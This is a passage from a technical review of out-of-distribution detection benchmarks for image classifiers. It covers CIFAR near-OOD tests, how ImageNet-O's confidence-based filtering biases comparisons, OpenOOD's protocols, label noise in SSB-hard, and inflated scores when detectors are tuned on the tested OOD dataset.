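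How much this matters depends on which dataset is ID. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so its buses, pickup trucks and streetcars together make up 3% of the OOD images for a CIFAR-10 classifier. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, CIFAR-10's automobiles and trucks make up 20% of the OOD images. Most of these may be clear cases, but the share of doubtful ones could still be much larger than for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

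Before 2021, the best AUROC with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD was about 85%, while several detectors had come close to 99% on SVHN. Fort and colleagues raised the CIFAR result to 96.2%. They took a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, which had already trained on ImageNet-21k, and continued its training on CIFAR-100. Their detector used the Mahalanobis distance. It takes the features f(x), the numbers that the network passes to its last layer, and measures how far they lie from the nearest class average μ_c, given the usual spread of features within a class, Σ:

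score(x) = −min over c of ½ (f(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

Even the MSP reached 92.1% on this network. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the Mahalanobis distance reached 98.5%. The type of network also mattered, since two ResNets with the same pretraining reached only 81.7% and 90.1% with CIFAR-100 as ID.

These results are now dated, and they need a qualification that applies to every large pre-trained model. ImageNet-21k contains labelled photographs of dogs, ships and trucks, so the pre-trained network had already learned CIFAR-10's classes, even though they were new to the final classifier. Fort and colleagues partly tested how much this helped by using a transformer trained on images without labels. It reached 88.8%, compared with 93.1% for a transformer trained with labels, whose training they stopped early to match the first one's accuracy. Labels therefore explain some of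 the gain, though the transformer trained without them still beat the earlier record.

Deliberately giving the model information about the OOD classes, in this case CIFAR-10, also improved detection. One example image per class raised AUROC to 98.7%, and ten raised it to 99.5%. Giving CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, only the names of the CIFAR-10 classes raised its AUROC from 69.5% to 94.7%. This is useful to an engineer who knows which unwanted objects to expect, but the scores are little evidence of how well a model detects objects that nobody thought to list.

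Fort and colleagues also tried the task themselves, looking at 3,780 images over three sessions and picking out those that belonged to a CIFAR-10 class. Their average AUROC was 95.9%. The transformer scored higher, at 98.5%, also with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, but the comparison is not quite fair because the network ranked all the images by familiarity, whereas a person who only clicks yes or no gives a single point on the ROC curve.

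*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced near-OOD images for CIFAR-100 classifiers that are harder to detect than CIFAR-10. For one vision transformer, three detector scores had an AUPR of 93% to 94% on CIFAR-10 but 66% to 87% on the new images. Whether a test set counts as near-OOD also depends on the distance measure. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) grouped OOD sets by their distance from the training images according to CLIP. SVHN, the standard far-OOD example, fell in the middle group for CIFAR classifiers.

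### Current scores and larger images

Ordinary CIFAR classifiers without such pre-training are still far from solving these tests. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compares post-hoc detectors on a ResNet-18 for each CIFAR dataset and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1k. The CIFAR classifiers are tested on two near-OOD sets (the other CIFAR dataset and TinyImageNet) and four far-OOD sets of digits, textures and scenes, following the OpenOOD project's groupings. The table gives AUROC and then FPR@95, in percent, each averaged over several OOD sets.

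| Detector | CIFAR-10 as ID | CIFAR-100 as ID | ImageNet-1k as ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.8 / 37.2 | 78.6 / 57.4 | 81.6 / 57.1 |
| ODIN | 86.3 / 63.8 | 79.5 / 58.5 | 83.6 / 55.4 |
| KNN | 92.2 / 27.5 | 81.7 / 56.2 | 82.6 / 48.8 |
| ASH | 77.4 / 81.6 | 79.8 / 61.4 | 88.7 / 37.0 |
| FOLD | 92.5 / 29.4 | 81.9 / 51.6 | 85.7 / 48.4 |
| FOLD, set automatically | 92.5 / 29.4 | 79.8 / 57.5 | 84.4 / 46.9 |

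KNN compares an image's features with those of the nearest training images. ASH removes the weaker activations and rescales the rest. FOLD, the new detector, measures how sharply the energy score curves around an image's features. The rows for the four older detectors come from OpenOOD's published results.

Ten years after Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the MSP, the best AUROC in this table is less than 3 points above the MSP's for CIFAR-10 and little more than 3 points above it for CIFAR-100. Even these gains may be overstated. When Park and colleagues chose FOLD's one adjustable setting from ID images alone, its CIFAR-100 AUROC was about a point better than the MSP's and its FPR@95 was no better. The averages also give twice as much weight to far-OOD sets as to near-OOD ones, so they don't show how well a detector does on the CIFAR pair alone.

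Good results on CIFAR don't reliably predict good results on larger images. Among the 13 older detectors that Park and colleagues listed, ASH had the lowest AUROC on CIFAR-10 and the highest on ImageNet-1k, while KNN fell from first to eleventh. The ImageNet test uses a different network and different OOD images, so many things could have caused the change. The network probably doesn't fully explain it, because ASH also ranked first among the older detectors on a 200-class version of ImageNet, where the classifier was a ResNet-18, the same as on CIFAR.

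Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier collected similar cases from earlier work. Using the highest logit instead of the highest probability makes little difference on CIFAR-10 but can help considerably on ImageNet. The Mahalanobis distance did well on CIFAR but gave unstable results on ImageNet until other researchers found that rescaling the features fixed much of the problem. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's explanation is that a network arranges its features differently when it has more classes to separate, and that each detector suits some arrangements better than others.

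Small images make both labeling and detection harder. Fort and colleagues noted that an automobile, a truck, a bus and a streetcar are even harder to tell apart at 32 by 32 pixels. A careful person would therefore also make some of the errors that detectors make on the CIFAR pair. With only ten training classes, a detector also never has to distinguish a new object from hundreds of similar known ones. Yang and colleagues named larger datasets such as ImageNet, which have high-resolution images and more complex content, as the next step for their method.

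## ImageNet-O: images chosen because a classifier was confidently wrong

ImageNet-O comes from *Natural Adversarial Examples* by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), who describe it as the first OOD test set collected for ImageNet classifiers. An adversarial example is usually an image altered to make a classifier fail. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that an attacker who can submit any picture doesn't need to alter one, because plenty of ordinary photographs already fool the classifier. They searched for such photographs and made two test sets from them, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O. The 2019 version of the paper covered only ImageNet-A. They added ImageNet-O in the version published in 2021.

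The names ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A are easy to confuse. ImageNet-A tests classification under difficult conditions. Its 7,500 photographs show objects from known classes, which a good classifier should name correctly, so all of them are ID in the sense used here. ImageNet-O has 2,000 photographs labelled as showing nothing from ImageNet-1k, and a good detector should reject them.

### From ImageNet-21k to 2,000 images

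For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and kept those that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong. They started with 81,413 pictures of dragonflies, for example, and an automatic filter left 8,925. They then limited how often each kind of misclassification could appear, which left 1,452, and picked 80 of those by eye.

For ImageNet-O they looked for the opposite mistake, a known label on an unknown object:

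1. They took ImageNet-21k, which they call ImageNet-22K, and removed the images that belong to ImageNet-1k.
2. They chose 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes as the ID classes.
3. They ran a ResNet-50 classifier for those 200 classes on the remaining images and kept the ones to which it gave a known label with high confidence.
4. They looked through these and selected 2,000 images of good quality.

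The 200 classes are mostly everyday objects and food, such as envelopes, toasters and bagels. Only 16 are animals, and none of those are dogs or cats. The OOD images come from outside all 1,000 classes, so they can also be used to test an ordinary ImageNet-1k classifier.

This design avoids some of the problems of the early CIFAR tests. The ID and OOD images come from the same collection, so a detector gains less by recognising the source. The filter should also remove images with an obvious giveaway, at least if the giveaway lowers a ResNet-50's confidence.

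### The metric and its chance level

Hendrycks and colleagues used the MSP over the 200 classes as the detector. They reported AUPR with the OOD images as positives, citing an argument that precision-recall curves are more informative than ROC curves when one group is much larger than the other.

ImageNet-1k has 50 validation images per class, so the 200 classes supply 10,000 ID images. The chance level of AUPR, which is the share of positives, is therefore

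2,000 / (2,000 + 10,000) = 16.67%

The lowest possible area under the precision-recall curve is about 8.8%. A detector would get this score if it ranked all 10,000 ID images as more anomalous than every OOD image, because its precision would still rise from near zero to 16.67% as it went through the OOD images.

### The original results

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues list results on both test sets for 27 networks in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*. The table shows the results for ten of these networks, in percent.

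| Network | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-O AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8 | 15.4 |
| VGG16 | 2.6 | 16.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2 | 16.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.2 | 16.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1 | 18.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 10.2 | 20.5 |
| DPN-98 | 9.2 | 21.1 |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4 | 23.9 |
| DeiT-tiny | 7.3 | 17.4 |
| DeiT-base | 28.2 | 24.8 |

Ten of the 27 networks scored below chance on ImageNet-O. The best network, the vision transformer DeiT-base, was only about a tenth of the way from chance to a perfect score.

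Larger networks did somewhat better than smaller ones of the same type. Squeeze-and-Excitation, an add-on that reweights a network's features, raised ResNet-50's score from 16.2% to 17.5% and the scores of deeper ResNets by about 0.7 points.

Extra training data had mixed effects. A ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained on Places365, a collection of scenes, had an AUPR of 14.9%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised it to 21.9%, but the OOD images also come from ImageNet-21k. They warned that the test becomes trivial for a model trained on the full collection, though it was still far from trivial for their own pretrained model.

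"Natural Adversarial Examples" also reports that training methods meant to make classifiers more robust hardly help on ImageNet-A or with OOD detection, but it gives numbers only for ImageNet-A. Training on images altered to fool the network raised accuracy there from 1.3% to 2.7% at best, and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same classes from 89.2% to 81.9%. Adding training images repainted in the style of artworks raised ImageNet-A accuracy to 2.1%.

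Changing the detector did not improve results. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the highest logit performed slightly worse than the highest probability across more than ten networks. A ResNet with an extra output trained to estimate its own confidence reached an AUPR of 14.3%. Training a ResNet-50 to predict image rotation as well, which had helped Ahmed and Courville detect held-out CIFAR-10 classes, left the AUPR at 16.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues left out ODIN because its settings require tuning on OOD images, and outlier exposure because its own developers had been unable to make it work on ImageNet-1k at the usual image size.

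### Why the reference model has to do badly

ImageNet-O contains images chosen because a ResNet-50 was confident about them, so a ResNet-50's poor result is largely a consequence of this selection. The selection also affects comparisons with other models.

Suppose a pool has 10,000 images of unknown objects, and three detectors each use a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. Detectors A and B are equally good and each wrongly accepts 3,000 images, but only 1,500 of those images fool both. Detector C is better and wrongly accepts 2,000, of which 1,200 also fool A. The benchmark's makers then keep only the 3,000 images that fooled A.

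| Invented example | Wrongly accepted in the whole pool | Wrongly accepted in the filtered set |
|---|---|---|
| A, used as the filter | 3,000 of 10,000 (30%) | 3,000 of 3,000 (100%) |
| B, as good as A | 3,000 of 10,000 (30%) | 1,500 of 3,000 (50%) |
| C, better than both | 2,000 of 10,000 (20%) | 1,200 of 3,000 (40%) |

On the filtered set, B has half the error rate of A without being any better. If B had done the filtering, A would have scored 50% and B 100%. C's lead over A is 60 points, but B gets 50 of those points just by making different mistakes. The comparison between B and C is fairer, since neither chose the images, although it still depends on how many of A's mistakes each of them shares. For any detector other than A, the filtered error rate is

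mistakes shared with A / all of A's mistakes

which can rise or fall while the detector's error rate on the whole pool stays the same.

A and B could also be two scores computed from the same network. The ImageNet-O filter used a ResNet-50's confidence, which is what the MSP measures, so the MSP on a ResNet-50 is at a disadvantage. A new post-hoc detector that beats it on ImageNet-O may do so partly because it ranks images differently. The highest logit did not benefit from this, presumably because it is usually high for the same images as the highest probability.

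In the example, A is wrong about every filtered image, but the real ResNet-50's AUPR was near chance, well above the 8.8% minimum. This is plausible because a ResNet-50 is also very confident about many ordinary ID photographs, and when both groups have high scores, their order is close to random.

Filtering by confidence also tends to collect mislabelled images. Suppose 500 images in a pool of 10,000 show a known object that the label doesn't mention, and the classifier is confident about 60% of these but only 10% of the rest. The filter keeps 300 of the mislabelled images and 950 of the others, so the mislabelled share rises from 5% to 24%. The classifier was right about the mislabelled images, and only a person can remove them. Hendrycks and colleagues did check by eye, but Bitterwolf and colleagues later found known objects in 20.2% of the ImageNet-O images they sampled and could judge.

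### Whether other networks make the same mistakes

The argument for filtering is that most randomly chosen images of unknown objects are easy, and a test full of them can't separate good detectors from mediocre ones. In the example, B wrongly accepts 30% of the pool but 50% of the filtered set, so filtering made the test harder for B too, even though it exaggerated B's advantage over A. The usefulness of such a test depends on how often other networks make the same mistakes as the classifier used for filtering.

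The 2021 results are good evidence that ResNet-50's mistakes carried over to other networks of the time. AlexNet, VGG16 and DenseNet-121, whose designs are quite different from ResNet-50's, all scored below chance. AlexNet, SqueezeNet and the smaller ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 had a lower AUPR than ResNet-50, although they were not used to choose the images. On ImageNet-A, which the makers also filtered with ResNet-50s, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 had the same accuracy.

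Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the shared failures to common tendencies among classifiers, using examples from ImageNet-A. One classifier labelled a dragonfly as a banana, presumably because of a yellow shovel nearby, and classifiers tend to label pictures with many thin lines as "harvestman" (a long-legged relative of spiders). A network that relies on colour, texture and background in this way could easily make the same kind of mistake with an unknown object.

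We lack a result for the same networks on an unfiltered sample of ImageNet-21k, with the same 200 ID classes. Without it, we can't tell how much of AlexNet's poor score comes from the filter and how much from AlexNet being a weak network that would do poorly on any images from that collection. The filter probably matters a good deal, because the MSP doesn't usually score at chance. It averaged an AUROC of 81.6% with ImageNet-1k as ID in the comparison by Park and colleagues.

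### Scores in 2026

The old results have little bearing on current networks. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, September 2026) compared eight classifiers, each with 21 post-hoc detectors, on ImageNet-O and 14 other OOD sets. EVA02-L, a network with 305 million parameters, did best on ImageNet-O, with an FPR@95 of 18.0% and an AUROC of 95.8%. It used the Mahalanobis++ detector, which scales all feature vectors to the same length before computing the Mahalanobis distance.

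ImageNet-OOD, a hand-checked set published in 2024, is another of the 14 sets and works well as a control. Its images also come from ImageNet-21k, but its makers chose them for their content and not for a classifier's mistakes. The table gives FPR@95 and then AUROC, in percent, each for the best of the 21 detectors.

| Network | Training besides ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
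| ResNet-50 | none | 69.2 / 79.5 | 64.1 / 85.6 |
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet-21k with labels | 38.4 / 91.5 | 36.5 / 91.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21k with labels | 32.8 / 93.2 | 35.5 / 93.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k with labels | 31.9 / 93.6 | 33.5 / 93.3 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | images without labels, then ImageNet-21k | 22.7 / 94.7 | 25.7 / 94.5 |
| EVA02-L | images without labels, then ImageNet-21k | 18.0 / 95.8 | 18.8 / 96.2 |
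| DINOv2-g | images without labels | 30.6 / 93.4 | 40.7 / 91.5 |
| DINOv3-7B | images without labels | 30.6 / 92.6 | 38.4 / 90.0 |

ResNet-50's AUROC is 6 points lower on ImageNet-O than on ImageNet-OOD. For the other seven networks, the difference ranges from 0.4 points lower to 2.6 points higher. One would expect this pattern if the filter had selected images that are hard mainly for networks like ResNet-50. Known objects in the ImageNet-O images can't explain this pattern, because recognising them should lower the AUROC of stronger networks more.

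ResNet-50 is also the only network in the table trained on ImageNet-1k alone, so the filter may have found either mistakes peculiar to ResNet-50 or mistakes typical of any network with so little training data. The 2021 results for AlexNet and DenseNet-121 point towards the second explanation. In either case, the filter no longer makes the test especially hard. For six of the seven larger networks, FPR@95 was lower on ImageNet-O than on the set built without a classifier filter.

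EVA02-L trained on ImageNet-21k, the source of the test images, so it may have seen these photographs with their correct labels. The two DINO networks learned from other large collections without labels and did about as well as ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-O, so a network can score fairly well without having seen the labels. But those collections could contain some of the same images, or at least the same kinds of object.

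Rozumnyi and colleagues also picked the best detector for each test set after seeing the results, so an engineer who has to choose one beforehand should expect to do somewhat worse. The size of the set is less of a concern, because with 2,000 images an FPR@95 of 18% has a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed images with known objects from a sample of ImageNet-O, and EVA02-L's best FPR@95 on the remaining 309 was 12.3%.

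ImageNet-O has been harder for models that match images to text. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight of these models without any training on ImageNet-1k. Each model compared the image with the names of the 1,000 known classes, and using the softmax probability of the best match as the score gave an average FPR@95 of 60.8%. Adding names of other things that an image could match instead lowered it to 47.6%. When the added names were the true labels of the ImageNet-O images, it fell to 19.0%, but this is only a limit on what such lists can achieve.

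### Old and new scores are not comparable

The 16% and 96% results are not directly comparable, because one is AUPR and the other is AUROC. Rozumnyi and colleagues also used 48,365 ID images from all 1,000 classes instead of 10,000 from 200, so the chance level of AUPR in their setup would be 2,000 / 50,365, or 4.0%.

The number of classes affects the scores as well. One of the two ResNet-50s that filtered ImageNet-A was an ordinary 1,000-class network of which Hendrycks and colleagues used only 200 logits. In such a network the remaining probabilities are scaled up until they sum to one:

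p₂₀₀(k) = p₁₀₀₀(k) / (sum of p₁₀₀₀ over the 200 classes)

Suppose the full network, shown an unknown fruit, assigns 10% probability to jackfruit, 1% in total to the other 199 classes in the subset, and 89% spread thinly over the 800 left out. With all 1,000 classes, its confidence is 10% and the detector will probably reject the image. If the probabilities are renormalized over the 200 classes, its confidence is 10/11, or 91%. If the ImageNet-O filter also computed confidence over only those 200 classes, some of its images may be difficult only for a 200-class classifier. This could help explain why even ResNet-50 now scores well above chance, along with better detectors and perhaps better-trained weights.

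### What an ImageNet-O score measures

An ImageNet-O score measures how well a detector rejects unknown objects that a ResNet-50 confidently mistook for known ones. For a network trained only on ImageNet-1k, a poor score suggests that it makes the same mistakes. A good score is harder to interpret because it may reflect better recognition of unknown objects in general, a different set of mistakes, or pretraining on the objects in the test.

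The score also isn't an estimate of how often a detector will fail in use, because the filter discarded every image that a ResNet-50 handled well. In the invented example, B makes 3,000 mistakes in the whole pool, and 1,500 of them are on images that the filter removed. A later network could fail confidently on many images that a ResNet-50 handled well, and ImageNet-O would contain none of them. Finding those failures requires either an unfiltered sample or a new search with the later network as the filter, and the new search would put that network at a disadvantage.

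## Shared protocols and the reliability of detector rankings

Before 2022, anyone who published a new OOD detector also chose the classifier, the OOD test sets and often the images used for tuning. Yang and colleagues built OpenOOD, a shared codebase and set of benchmarks, partly because some papers reported results only on datasets where their detector did well. Scores on some popular test sets had passed 99%, so a new record meant little. Differences in image preprocessing also made results hard to compare, even on the same test set.

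In 2023, Zhang and colleagues charted which ID and OOD datasets more than 100 papers from leading conferences used and found no consistent pattern. This inconsistency had persisted even though the first version of OpenOOD had been out for a year.

### OpenOOD and its groups

OpenOOD gives every detector the same classifier, test images and tuning images. The first version ran 35 methods on nine benchmarks, five of which came from anomaly detection and open-set recognition. It used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1k. Yang and colleagues admitted that running every method only once was a weakness.

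Version 1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, includes 40 methods. It adds two transformers for ImageNet-1k and a 200-class version of ImageNet for researchers with less computing power. It also repeats each experiment over three training runs, except on ImageNet-1k. The table shows how the two versions group their OOD sets. Among the ImageNet-1k sets, Species and iNaturalist contain photographs of living things, OpenImage-O comes from a large photograph collection called OpenImages, and NINCO is a set that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked by hand.

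| Training set | Version | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | 2022 | the other CIFAR dataset, TinyImageNet | MNIST, FashionMNIST, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | 1.5 | the other CIFAR dataset, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1k | 2022 | Species, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O, OpenImage-O | Textures, MNIST, SVHN |
| ImageNet-1k | 1.5 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

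For CIFAR, OpenOOD uses the 2021 relabelling to remove images from the OOD test sets that show a training class. The published descriptions of both OpenOOD versions give the number of Places365 images removed as 1,305 for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although the relabelling found 2,727 with CIFAR-100 objects. If the descriptions are right, at least 1,400 of these images, about 4% of the Places365 set, still count as far-OOD for a CIFAR-100 classifier.

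The meaning of "near" changed between the versions. In 2022, near-OOD sets had only a semantic shift, while far-OOD sets also had an obvious change of style. Version 1.5 still divides the CIFAR sets by content, with objects in near-OOD images and digits, textures or scenes in far-OOD images. For ImageNet-1k, Zhang and colleagues found it hard to define such a division across 1,000 varied classes, so they grouped the sets by detection difficulty. This moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O from near-OOD to far-OOD. Lower scores on ImageNet's near-OOD group therefore don't show that similar objects are harder to detect, because the sets were assigned to that group for their low scores.

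The ranking also changed with the new test sets. In 2022, KNN had the best near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1k, at 80.8%, compared with 69.3% for the MSP. In version 1.5, also with a ResNet-50, KNN had 71.1% and the MSP 76.0%. Part of the reason is probably ImageNet-O, whose makers chose images on which a ResNet-50's MSP fails. Zhang and colleagues dropped ImageNet-O and criticised another library for keeping it. They also fixed some bugs between versions, so the test sets may not explain the whole change.

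### Validation images and the leaderboard

For CIFAR, version 1.5 sets aside 1,000 ID test images and 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes as validation images for tuning. For ImageNet-1k, it sets aside 5,000 ID images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. The software tries several settings for a detector, keeps the one with the highest AUROC on the validation images, and uses it on every test set.

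TinyImageNet and OpenImage-O are also test sets in the same benchmark, so a detector is tuned on data from the same source as one of its test sets, though never on the same images.

OpenOOD also has an online leaderboard, which lists each entry's near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC alongside its classifier's accuracy, network type and training method. In the version printed in the paper, the top ImageNet-1k entry combined ASH with a ResNet-50 trained on AugMix images, which blend a photograph with altered copies of it. Its near-OOD AUROC was 82.2%, compared with 78.2% for ASH on an ordinary ResNet-50. An entry's rank can therefore depend heavily on its classifier.

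The shared protocol makes results repeatable. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) reimplemented six detectors and ran them on the same ResNet-50. Four of the six matched OpenOOD's near-OOD AUROC to within 0.02 points. Their far-OOD results were 0.1 to 1.3 points lower.

### SSB-hard

Half of the near-OOD score on ImageNet-1k comes from SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 ImageNet-21k classes. In a 2023 audit, Bitterwolf and colleagues found many objects from the training classes in these images, and confirmed as OOD only 208 of the 400 they inspected.

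Zhang and colleagues responded by computing the AUROC of 19 post-hoc detectors on both the full set and the 208 confirmed images, and they did the same for other audited sets. Most detectors scored higher on the confirmed images in two of these, by about 10 points on Species and 5 on Places. Version 1.5 uses neither set. The differences were smaller on SSB-hard, so they concluded that the full set was still reasonable to use.

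But the differences on SSB-hard go in opposite directions for different detectors, so they can affect the ranking. The table gives AUROC in percent. The last column is the near-OOD average recalculated with the SSB-hard result on the confirmed images instead of the full SSB-hard result.

| Detector | Full SSB-hard | 208 confirmed images | Published near-OOD average | Recalculated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
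| ASH | 72.9 | 71.7 | 78.2 | 77.6 |
| ReAct | 73.0 | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.1 |
| RMDS | 71.8 | 77.2 | 77.0 | 79.7 |
| MSP | 72.1 | 75.6 | 76.0 | 77.8 |
| GradNorm | 71.9 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 71.1 |

ReAct caps unusually high activations. RMDS compares an image's Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class with its distance to the training data as a whole. GradNorm uses the size of a gradient in the last layer.

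ASH has the best published average of the 19 detectors, but when the averages are recalculated, RMDS is first and ASH is sixth, just behind the MSP. ASH's lead may therefore depend on images that shouldn't be in the test. The recalculation doesn't prove that RMDS is better, because with only 208 images, each AUROC has a standard error of 1 to 2 points.

GradNorm's results are the most worrying. If the 400 inspected images are representative, its AUROC must be about 76% on the unconfirmed images for its AUROC on the full set to be 71.9%. It would then reject images that may show known objects more readily than images that certainly don't, and this would raise its AUROC on the full set.

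### No detector wins everywhere

*No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), by Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, had already reported that detectors perform inconsistently across datasets. According to Zhang and colleagues, it covered three detectors (the MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance) and three small datasets. Version 1.5 reached the same conclusion with many more methods and with ImageNet. The table gives near-OOD and then far-OOD AUROC, in percent, for seven of the post-hoc detectors in version 1.5. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far an image's features lie outside the main directions in which the training features vary.

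| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Highest logit | 87.5 / 91.1 | 81.1 / 79.7 | 76.5 / 89.6 |
| RMDS | 89.8 / 92.2 | 80.2 / 82.9 | 77.0 / 86.4 |
| KNN | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ViM | 88.7 / 93.5 | 75.0 / 81.7 | 72.1 / 92.7 |
| ReAct | 87.1 / 90.4 | 80.8 / 80.4 | 77.4 / 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 78.2 / 95.7 |

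Among post-hoc detectors, five lead at least one of the six comparisons, and only ASH leads two. Some of the leads are tiny. On CIFAR-100's near-OOD sets, seven post-hoc detectors score within one point of one another.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier investigated what detector rankings depend on, in an analysis first posted in November 2025 and since revised. They tested 22 detector scores on a VGG-13 trained from scratch and a fine-tuned vision transformer, with several training methods and five runs of each. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 grouped into 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet as training sets, and sorted the OOD sets into near, middle and far groups with CLIP.

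Their main metrics, AURC and AUGRC, track how many mistakes a system makes as it accepts a growing share of images, starting with the ones it is most confident about. They used statistical tests to find the scores that they couldn't tell apart from the best one, rather than naming a single winner.

With the VGG-13, the energy score and the highest logit did best on near-OOD sets. Scores based on where an image's features lie relative to the classes or the boundaries between them did best on far-OOD sets. With the transformer, no type of score clearly did best on near-OOD sets. A score based on the error in reconstructing features after compressing them usually did best on the middle group, and other scores did best on the far group. The choice of metric mattered less. When FPR@95 replaced AUGRC, the score that AUGRC ranked best was still among the best in 83% of the 48 conditions.

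Three of their six OOD sets were iSUN, cropped LSUN and resized LSUN, apparently the same files that ODIN popularized. Zhang and colleagues had excluded the resized files because of their artifacts. Some of the differences between near-OOD and far-OOD winners could therefore come from how the detectors respond to resizing.

Even the training recipe can change which detector performs best. Krumpl and colleagues, as cited by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, compared 21 detectors on eight OOD sets, using 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. No detector was best for every recipe.

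Ideally, an engineer could predict the right detector from the network alone. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how tightly each class's features cluster and how well they align with the last layer's weights, and trained a simple model to turn these measurements into a shortlist of about eight detection scores. They trained it on VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18 networks. On near-OOD sets, the best score on the shortlist was on average 0.93 AUGRC points worse than the best of all 22, compared with 2.08 points for the best fixed choice. This comparison favors the shortlist because only its best score counts, but it also beat random shortlists of the same size. On 47 ImageNet networks, however, a random shortlist did about as well, so the method doesn't yet solve the problem for larger classifiers.

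### Testing on an unseen dataset

These comparisons mostly involve detectors with few or no adjustable settings. Other detectors learn from OOD images, for example how to weight several scores when combining them. Researchers usually test such a detector on new images from the same OOD dataset. This shows that it hasn't just memorised images, but it may still have learned to recognise that dataset.

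Lee and Kang measured how much of the reported improvement comes from this, in a preprint from October 2026. They split the ID test images into halves A and B, and each OOD dataset into two halves as well. For each OOD dataset t, they then compared two procedures:

1. In the usual test, the detector learns from A and the first half of t. They score it on B and the second half of t.
2. In the held-out test, the detector learns from A and the first halves of all the other OOD datasets. They score it on exactly the same images as before.

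The only difference is whether the detector has seen dataset t, so they call the average gap in AUROC the inflation:

inflation = average over t of (usual AUROC − held-out AUROC)

They ran this with the OOD sets of OpenOOD 1.5 on 11 public ImageNet classifiers and six types of network they trained on CIFAR-100.

They also needed a starting point that learns nothing from OOD images, and built a score called VarRatio for the purpose. It uses the squared Mahalanobis distances d_c from an image's features to each class average:

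S(x) = log(smallest d_c) − log(variance of d_c across the classes)

VarRatio has no constant to tune. For both training sets, it had the highest average AUROC of the 11 detectors compared, but on CIFAR-100's near-OOD sets it scored 76.5%, below the MSP's 78.1%.

The table gives AUROC in percent. The one-constant detector uses a similar score, the smallest distance minus α times the variance, where α is the constant.

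| What the detector learns from OOD images | ImageNet-1k, usual | ImageNet-1k, held-out | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant, from OpenOOD's validation source | 89.40 | 89.41 | 80.74 | 80.73 |
| One constant, from the tested dataset | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| Weights for 13 scores | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
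| A small network on the same 13 scores | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
| A linear fit on all features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

Switching from VarRatio to the linear fit raises the usual AUROC on ImageNet-1k by 9.78 points but the held-out AUROC by only 2.52, so about three quarters of the apparent gain disappears when the OOD dataset is new. On CIFAR-100, the switch raises the usual AUROC by 13.67 points but lowers the held-out AUROC by 6.14. A researcher who relied on the usual test would think the linear fit had nearly solved the problem on CIFAR-100, even though it does worse on new datasets than using no OOD images.

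The gap is even larger at a fixed threshold. On ImageNet-1k, the linear fit's FPR@95 rises from 5.0% in the usual test to 35.3% in the held-out one. On CIFAR-100, it rises from 26.2% to 79.8%, while VarRatio's is 72.7%.

Having too many parameters explains little of this. When Lee and Kang increased the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000 with the same 13 scores as input, the held-out AUROC on ImageNet-1k fell by only 0.34 points. Whether the detector could tell which class an image was close to mattered more.

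They tested this by giving two detectors an image's distances to all the classes. The first received the distances in class order, so it could learn, for example, that the images in one OOD dataset tend to lie close to the honeycomb class. The second received the same distances sorted by size, which hides the classes they belong to. Inflation on ImageNet-1k was 8.3 points with the class order and 3.1 without it. On CIFAR-100 it was 16.8 and 6.8, and the class-ordered version had the larger inflation on all 17 networks.

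For linear detectors, the effect has a simple geometric explanation. Let Δ_t be the vector from the average ID features to the average features of dataset t. A detector that learned from t points along Δ_t, while one that learned from the other datasets points along their average displacement. If θ_t is the angle between these two directions, the separation lost by not having seen t is

‖Δ_t‖ × (1 − cos θ_t)

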